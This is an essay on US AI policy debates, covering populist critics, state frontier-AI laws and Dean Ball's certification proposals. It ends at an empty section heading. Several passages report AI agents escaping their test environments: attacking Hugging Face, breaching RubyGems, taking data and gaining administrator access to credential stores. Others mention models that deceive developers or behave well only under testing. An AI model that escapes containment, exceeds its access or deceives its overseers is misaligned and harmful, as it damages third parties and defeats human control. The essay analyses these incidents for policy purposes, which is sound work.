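Hawley bases his religious objection on the Bible's teaching that people are creatures, not gods. He thinks many AI developers are transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome death and the other limits of the human body. He traced transhumanism to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley emphasized the words "a few" and argued that people who despise ordinary human limits will come to despise ordinary people and want to rule them.

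The newsletter Faster, Please! mocked this as the theory that AI is mostly a transhumanist plot. Hawley left himself open to this by saying that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", a claim that no evidence about the boosters could disprove. Doctors also try to overcome the limits of the body, and few Christians object. But part of his worry is about bargaining power, and it does not depend on theology or anyone's motives. Employers and governments have had to bargain with ordinary people partly because they needed their labour, and they might bargain less if they no longer needed it. Religious concern about AI extends well beyond Hawley. Around three dozen church leaders signed a letter asking Trump to have the government vet frontier models, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*.

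### Old opponents

Many conservatives already distrusted the technology companies over social media, especially their suspension of Trump's accounts in January 2021. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) notes that earlier National Conservatism conferences had discussed technology mainly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and American culture. Hawley tied these complaints to AI, saying that smartphones, social media and algorithms had each moved power from the public to the companies, and that the same people would now control AI.

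On the day Hawley gave his speech, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump at a White House dinner. *The right’s looming war over AI*, an article in the evangelical magazine WORLD, observed that Zuckerberg had until recently been a pariah on the right. For the populists, the companies' new friendship with Trump is no reason to trust them, because executives who changed sides once can do it again. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the companies' power, but a weaker one for giving that power to federal officials, who also change with elections.

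### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley would nevertheless give federal officials a great deal of power. On 29 September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order and SB 1047. Such a developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons. On request, it would have to hand over:

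- the model's code and weights;
- the data it used for training;
- the software through which people use the model, and details of its training and design.

A developer that did not comply could not sell access to the model or let people download it. It would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit.

The department would run classified tests in which experts try to break the model's safeguards, and would give the developer a report. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it would recommend a permanent system to Congress, covering licensing requirements and ways of monitoring computing hardware. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would prepare options for controlling it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

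The bill requires developers to take part in evaluations and supply information, but it sets no standard that a model has to pass, so a cooperative company could release a model that had done badly. Officials might still delay a release by asking for more material. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill's requirements when it reported that a developer could not release a model until it met safety criteria.

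In other respects the bill goes further than Biden or California did. Biden's order asked companies how they guarded their weights, while this bill would let the government demand the weights themselves. It also lacks SB 1047's exemption for people who adapt a model cheaply, so a startup that substantially modified a very large open-weight model could owe more in a week than it had raised from investors.

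The definitions are also broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that deviates from its operators' rules, which could describe a chatbot that swears against its operator's instructions. Alongside sabotage and weapons, the department would study the populists' main worry, the risk of "a significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, though it is hard to see how a laboratory test could measure it.

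In a May 2026 letter from the conservative group Humans First, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for full licensing of frontier models, with mandatory testing and government approval before release. They compared the models to aircraft and nuclear materials, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Few Democrats were proposing anything so intrusive in 2025. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories also included Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for AI safety rules for years, so the letter was partly a joint effort with safety advocates.

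### Sanders and the populist left

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, has gone further than Hawley. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing new data centres while Congress wrote rules for AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced models would then need federal approval before deployment, and that the bill's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

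The ban's loose definition would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and a lawyer could argue that today's frontier models already qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that matches people in most domains, works on its own for long periods and can potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

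Sanders and Bannon appeared on the same stage in Washington on 15 September 2026, at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both attacked the power of the technology companies, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that they had opposite plans for China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before regulating at home.

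Sanders and Hawley also differ over what should happen to workers. Sanders has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace people with machines, so he could accept a good deal of automation if workers shared the gains. Hawley wants people to keep their jobs. Both may be relying on weak forecasts. Sanders's Senate staff used ChatGPT to produce the estimate behind their 2025 warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years.

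Even when left and right want the same measure, they may not be able to pass it together. Hawley's November list of priorities included the data-centre moratorium, ending federal money for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and passing the SAVE America Act, a Republican elections bill. Sanders could vote for a moratorium alone, but not for a package that included the other two measures.

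### Would these limits help China?

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues reply that America should not slow down. At his hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that had hacked outside systems, Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Rick Scott of Florida made the same argument, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that Xi would do nothing to hinder AI.

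Bannon argues that America can regulate AI at home without losing its lead if it denies China the means to catch up. If Rhodium Group is right about the lead that strict controls would give the United States, a few weeks of testing would not erase that lead. But the American lead consists largely of chips in data centres, so the moratorium that Hawley and Sanders want would reduce the advantage Bannon is counting on. Sanders's treaty would avoid this problem if China agreed to it and the United States could verify China's compliance.

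The China argument is much weaker against the populists' other proposals. China gains nothing important if an American chatbot has to check a child's age, or if a company has to report layoffs. A ban on driverless trucks would make American freight more expensive, but it would not weaken the army much.

Hawley and Humans First also dispute what winning means. Hawley listed victory over China among the promises the industry uses to sell AI, and the letter to Trump said that America First meant "the protection of our people first". Someone who expects AI to take Americans' work and independence has little reason to want it sooner. The weakness of this position is that a much stronger China might also threaten American workers, even if Congress had passed rules to protect them.

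### What they have voted for

Republican senators have voted for much less than Hawley and Bannon ask for. Nearly all of them voted to strike the moratorium on state laws in July 2025, but this only preserved the states' existing powers and put no new duty on any company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had no Republican co-sponsor in the tracker behind AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a year after introducing it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the midterms.

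The clearest test on electricity prices came on 30 September 2026, when a bill from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, won only 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. The House had passed it by 417 to 3. Boudreaux (2026), in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*, counted four Democrats in favour, so nearly every Republican must have supported it. But the bill only required regulators to consider charging large power users for the upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Democrats wanted a mandatory rule, and they also did not want to help Husted just before a close election. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators in either party would accept a strict rule.

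Hawley has found partners more easily among Democrats. In October he and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, but the new majority may be more willing than his own party to bring his bills to a vote.

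## The case for binding safety rules on frontier developers

Hawley and Bannon want the government to control frontier developers largely because they distrust the people who run them. Advocates of safety rules argue that even honest executives may have too little incentive to take precautions. A developer may not have to pay for the harm its model does to strangers, and it may lose customers to a less careful rival if it takes extra precautions. The advocates therefore want the law to impose some duties before an accident happens. They include state legislators such as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly; campaign groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety; and Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules it supports.

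### Why good intentions may not be enough

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was a fairly clear example. Hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed that November. Bonta argued that people who merely use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

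Lawsuits can make the developer pay some of the cost, as Sacks hopes, but only after the victims discover the intrusion and trace it to someone. For the largest harms, lawsuits also face the judgment-proof problem, in which the damages exceed what the defendant can pay.

Competition can discourage a precaution even when it would pay for itself. Suppose two developers could each spend another month testing a model, and each would save $100 million in expected losses by doing so. If both wait, each loses $50 million in delayed sales and comes out $50 million ahead. If only one waits, it loses the same $50 million plus $250 million in business to its rival, and comes out $200 million behind. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if a rule had made them wait.

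The numbers are invented, but OpenAI has planned for this kind of competitive pressure. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety tests, so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose publicly any such change. Caution is not always a competitive disadvantage, since a hospital may prefer a supplier whose agents stay within their set limits, but customers can favor cautious suppliers only if they can tell which ones are cautious.

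Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI responded to Bonta's subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. But if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, its customers could hardly have judged for themselves.

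### From disclosure to a halt

The mildest proposal is a transparency law, such as California's SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored that bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Support for such laws extends well beyond safety groups. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI also published Lyons's attack on government vetting, but the two positions are compatible because a company can publish a plan without government approval.

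A stricter rule would require independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, opposed making SB 53 the national standard partly because it does not require audits. The group's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

A power to block releases is stricter, though a release still goes ahead unless an official objects or the law forbids it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, which Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in New York, would have barred releases that posed certain risks. The Center for AI Safety supported a similar duty in California, where its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. The centre is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement, signed by Altman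 and Amodei among others, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

California may soon go further. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would let the state's emergency agency suspend a model's training, use or release. The state would also assign evaluators to oversee large developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor the bill. *RTFB*, a sympathetic reading by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), describes the bill as SB 53 with "actual enforcement" and a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

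Licensing is stricter still. Bannon and the other signatories of the Humans First letter want it, as Blumenthal and Hawley did in 2023.

Groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to halt the development of more capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody knows how to control a machine much cleverer than people, and that such a machine could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If they are right, audits and licences would fail just when people most needed them. But their argument is about machines that nobody has built, and a halt would also delay many useful ones. California also has a moratorium bill, SB 11, which arrived on the same day as AB 1. Mowshowitz reports that Soares nevertheless welcomed the milder bills.

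### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law that requires audits, and Anthropic has endorsed a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluators, according to Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's blog. Anthropic has commercial reasons to support such rules. It already publishes safety plans, so a duty to publish them adds little work, and it sells itself to businesses as the careful developer. Illinois lawmakers also amended their bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that the changes clarified who could serve as an auditor and how to protect proprietary information.

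None of this makes the rules bad. If being cautious puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, a company that wants to be careful should want its rivals bound by the same rules. But a company that wanted only to burden its rivals might support the same laws, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the laws would make anyone safer. Its warnings about its own models deserve similar care, because calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is very capable.

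### What California, New York and Illinois require

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, helped lead the group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it.

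The three state laws cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under SB 53, these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they explain how they test for dangerous abilities, when they add safeguards, how they protect a model's weights and how they manage risks from models used internally.

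The law addresses catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Smaller frontier developers must produce a simpler report, similar to the label that a16z would require instead of a safety plan. Large developers must also send a summary of the risks from internal use of their models to Cal OES, the state's emergency agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

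| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
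| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The maximum had been $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis of the final amendments. Sources differ on the limit in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives $3 million for repeat violations, but the firm's later alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

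Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and lawmakers replaced most of its text with California's wording. They dropped the ban on risky releases and the audit requirement, but kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power may matter more than the fines, because the department can clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature.

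Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports this requirement and explains that the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass, and an auditor who depends on the company for fees may hesitate to fail it. AB 1 is meant to avoid the second problem by having the state assign the evaluators.

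SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, as O’Melveny notes, and employees can sue over retaliation. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly protects people whose job is to manage safety risks, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who use them, while New York relies mostly on its general labour law.

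### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards to stop such models deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

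The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a stated standard only because the company had published a framework. But OpenAI wrote the promise in that framework and then offered its own interpretation of it. A law that requires developers to follow their own plans also gives them a reason to keep those plans vague.

SB 53, California's main AI safety law, may not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, one of the most alarming AI accidents so far. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. Lawmakers had narrowed some of the law's incident categories to cases of actual harm. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more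 likely.

Bonta opened an investigation after the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. He relied on older laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants an injunction, the return of improper profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. A nonprofit has also sued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Libertarians can fairly say that existing law gave both plaintiffs a way into court, but both sued after the attack, and Bonta says he still has not received a full account of OpenAI's other incidents.

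California does not yet appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. It is also hard to tell how well companies have complied with the duty to report incidents, because Cal OES has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing annual reports, which will not name the companies (Fisher Phillips). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step, but they think California must get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and now works at Anthropic.

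### Is the evidence still too thin?

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 called the harms it was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical". Two years later, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In some of these cases, according to Stanciuc, agents got into RubyGems, a repository of code that many applications use, interfered with the Wikimedia Foundation and took data from Australian government websites. Some reached records of employees' names, birth dates and addresses. In one case they gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys.

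OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem. Its spokesman complained that California's suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a good defence in court, but it strengthens the case for binding rules, because a problem that every developer has is a reason to regulate them all.

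These incidents are good evidence that models can break out of the environments where companies test them, and that a leading company can fail to notice. Both claims had been speculative. In an August letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), a group of state attorneys general made the second point, complaining that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was really isolated.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. None of the known cases came close to SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The count of 80 should also be compared with the number of tests OpenAI runs, which is enormous, and some of the incidents were probably trivial. And we can't infer much from an agent stealing passwords about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

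A run of accidents without a disaster is not very reassuring. If each of 80 incidents had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and none did, that chance could still be as high as 3.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The real figure is probably far lower for the models OpenAI was testing in 2026. It could be higher for more capable models, and we could not tell from the old incidents by how much. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

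Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may lock in bad rules and one that waits may act too late. SB 53 partly addresses it by making companies produce the evidence. Thin evidence is therefore a poor objection to reporting duties or audits, which exist to improve it, though it is a better objection to licensing or a halt, which impose large burdens at once. The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for letting someone stop an experiment that has escaped, and for applying rules to models before their release. OpenAI's agents did their damage to Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

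## Policy scholars who accept some rules but fear state control of AI

A rule that covers a developer's tests gives somebody power over the most capable models before the public has seen them. Several policy scholars accept the need for such rules but fear that the state will end up controlling the technology. The best known is Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. After leaving the White House he became a scholar at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI.

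Ball leads a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, which works on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He started on 6 July (Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026)). He sees the frontier laboratories as a new centre of political and economic power, and thought he could not understand them from outside. He may still publish his own views. His main proposals predate the job, so OpenAI did not pay for them, although one would shield developers from lawsuits. What he writes now deserves more caution because OpenAI employs him.

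### Ball's case against a government monopoly

In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball called a society "a kind of information processing system". Millions of people try a new model, discover what it does well and badly, and argue about it. Some of what they learn reaches Congress. If a few officials keep the best models to themselves, they lose nearly all of this help. Ball guessed that about 20 people were then improvising the government's AI policy, 15 of them without much background in the subject.

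Trump's June order on voluntary testing worried Ball for this reason. Intelligence agencies would run most of the programme and classify its details, so they might test models the public had never heard of against secret standards. Ball said he would object whoever was president.

The libertarians use a similar argument from Hayek against regulators in general. Ball uses his mainly against secrecy, and wants Congress to make the rules in public. His argument supports publishing safety plans and test results, but it is weaker where the knowledge itself is dangerous. If a million people explore how a model could help design a pathogen, society learns a good deal, but a few people who want to release one also learn from the results.

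Ball also has a political reason for wanting AI to spread widely. "I want all the capitalists on the side of AI," he said. If every bank and university depends on AI, a government that tries to seize it will make powerful enemies. He conceded that a president might commandeer computing power under the Defense Production Act, but he thought the state and the laboratories needed each other too much for that.

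Two months later he gave a reason to doubt this protection. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) worried, much as Hawley did, that people will lose their bargaining power once the state no longer needs their labour. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, and data centres could replace wage earners as a source of revenue. A state that no longer needs its people to cooperate may not need its banks or universities to cooperate either.

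People can also use a model without controlling it. Most rent AI from a few companies, and when Anthropic shut off its newest models in June 2026, all users of those models lost access. Open-weight models would spread control as well as use, but Ball calls himself only a "spiritual supporter" of open source, because he finds its economics and the national security problems "pretty rough". He also does not want complete decentralisation. In his August post he rejected a world in which any individual could easily harm thousands of people, and accepted that a small class of risks needs collective action. He would rather set powerful institutions against each other, as the American founders did. His essay "Clawed" applied his distrust of state power to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

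### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball doesn't think it is enough to punish people who misuse AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he imagined AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to chase each one, while the developer that might have prevented them all would have little duty to try. He therefore wants developers to have some duties. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued that the law should single out companies rather than models for these duties.

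Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration and left open what the law should require, which could range from regular disclosures to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants undergo.

They compared the regulation of drugs with that of banks. A regulator can approve a drug once because it usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but regulators watch the bank itself because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. Frontier developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and because some of the worst risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or the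 company might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing theft and sabotage.

Disclosure also becomes simpler. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new", which is hard when a developer adjusts its models almost weekly. A company can instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

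### One developer under two thresholds

Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its new model took 7 × 10^25 operations of basic training and 1.5 × 10^25 of further training by trial and error. An older model used another 2 × 10^25 operations to write the practice problems. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations covers the new model only if those operations count, because they raise the total from 0.85 × 10^26 to 1.05 × 10^26.

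Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such puzzles, including whether to count a training run that fails and has to restart. The company's lawyers would prefer the answer that exempted the model, and two states might answer differently.

A cost threshold, like the one in SB 1047, also becomes less effective as computing gets cheaper. If a model costs $120 million to train this year, an equally dangerous one will cost $60 million when the price of computing halves, and a law that starts at $100 million will not cover it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) discusses this criticism of SB 1047. Without a cost threshold, however, cheaper computing brings more and more small companies under the law.

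Under the $1 billion spending threshold, the law covers the company before it has trained either model, and nobody has to count operations. If the company uses hundreds of copies of the smaller model as researchers on its own computers, the law can require it to report that too. Whether this would prevent an accident like OpenAI's depends on the duties in the law, but the company could not argue that its experiment was too small to be covered.

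If a rival spent only $200 million a year and built an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the model threshold would cover it but the spending threshold would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about a large company splitting its research among subsidiaries, because courts already see through such arrangements in banking and bankruptcy, and the trick would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies.

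California, New York and Illinois combine the two approaches, but they measure the company by its revenue. Revenue is a poor measure here because a laboratory funded by investors can spend billions while selling almost nothing. A law that covered any company meeting either a spending threshold or a computation threshold would catch both companies in the example. The counting problem would remain, but only for developers below the spending threshold.

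### Certification in return for limited liability

Ball does not trust a single government regulator to write the standards. Libertarians mostly expect AI companies to capture such a regulator. Ball thinks that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose income AI threatens, would also lobby it to hold the technology back. He also doubts the courts, where judges and juries with no expertise would set the first standards in whatever cases happened to reach them. By his account, only about half of the money awarded in injury suits goes to the victims. He compares an AI developer to a telephone company, which people cannot sue over a swindler's call.

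His alternative would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private certifiers.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses a certifier, which publishes safety standards and audits the developer every year.
3. While the developer holds a certificate, people cannot sue it for injuries or losses that others cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
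4. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, and the commission can withdraw the certifier's licence.

Ball took much of this from "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Ball hopes that competition between certifiers will keep costs down and produce better ways of testing.

Ball's proposed liability shield would cover only misuse by others. In April 2025 he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company should probably face lawsuits. His plan would not have protected OpenAI, his future employer, from lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face fifteen months later.

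California considered a version of the idea in SB 813, a bill from state senator Jerry McNerney sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow. The first draft was more generous than Ball's plan, since it protected everyone involved with a certified system unless they did harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that a company could notice serious faults in certified self-driving software, send its cars out anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. Ball's exception for recklessness would probably have covered that case. The committee weakened the shield to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

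SB 813 became law in September 2026. The official summary of the final version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) no longer mentions protection from lawsuits. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", but developers need not use them, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A developer might still want a good report to show hospitals and banks, and Ball expected reputation to matter, but the incentive to seek an inspection is now weakest for the developers who most need one.

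Other lawmakers have turned to mandatory inspection. Illinois will require audits, and under a federal draft from June 2026, CAISI would license verifiers and large developers would have to hire one twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia is studying the idea. Lawmakers have therefore taken up Ball's idea of private inspectors faster than his proposal to give developers legal protection in exchange for accepting inspection.

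### Who checks the certifier?

Private certifiers would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Illinois, since their clients would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The problem could be worse in AI because there are few customers. If three certifiers shared nine frontier developers equally, a certifier that upset one developer could lose a third of its clients.

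Ball's answer is to punish a certifier's clients collectively. When the commission withdraws the certifier's licence, all of them lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives a careful developer a reason to avoid a lenient certifier. The idea is clever, but the penalty may be too severe to use. Officials would hesitate to expose several of the country's most important companies to lawsuits at once, much as they hesitated to let large banks fail. Fines, or a ban on taking new clients, would be more believable threats.

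Ball also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff may come from the industry. These measures address personal conflicts of interest but leave the fees in place. Anthropic has proposed that the government or a pooled fund pay evaluators, and California's AB 1 would have the state assign them. Assigning evaluators would remove most of the competition that Ball values, but that loss is probably worth accepting while there are so few developers.

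SB 813's first draft was careless about this problem, because it would have let certifiers audit their own independence. Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations were qualified to be certifiers and that it was one of them. The free-market Reason Foundation welcomed the bill in *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* but urged caution about who would do the certifying. The host of The Cognitive Revolution questioned Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman for *Private Governance* and concluded that any such system depends on some people doing a good job in key roles. Some of those people would be officials, who would have to understand AI well enough to recognise a bad certifier.

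### Hammond and the capacity of the state

Samuel Hammond, an economist and colleague of Ball's at the Foundation for American Innovation, worries that officials will not be able to do such work. In "AI and Leviathan", a series of essays from 2023, he argued that AI could give people new powers faster than institutions can adapt. Courts and agencies can cope partly because suing and appealing are expensive. If everyone had an AI lawyer, new cases might overwhelm the courts.

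Hammond illustrated the choice with imaginary X-ray glasses. People could get used to less privacy, cover themselves with materials that block the rays, or ask the government to ban the glasses. To find every pair, the government would need to watch people closely. Hammond fears both a state too weak to keep order and one that keeps it through surveillance. He wants agencies to use AI themselves so they can keep up without becoming oppressive.

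He also supports oversight of frontier developers, though he thinks most other AI regulation is premature. In "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024) he defended computation thresholds as a temporary and fairly light way to identify the companies worth watching. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to identify them by how much they spend, but all three want to watch the same few companies.

Hammond and Ball draw different lessons from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip controls. Hammond asked Congress in 2024 to support the agency better. Ball cites that testimony as evidence that Congress neglects even work that both parties favour, and expects it to neglect an AI regulator too. The smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests that both men are partly right. But a system of private certifiers would still need public money, because the commission overseeing them would depend on the same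 Congress.

Software that lets a tax office answer every letter in a minute could also let the police read everyone's letters, so making the state more capable does not necessarily make it safer. Hammond's programme therefore needs stricter legal limits as agencies become more capable, or it could produce the automated state that Ball fears.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

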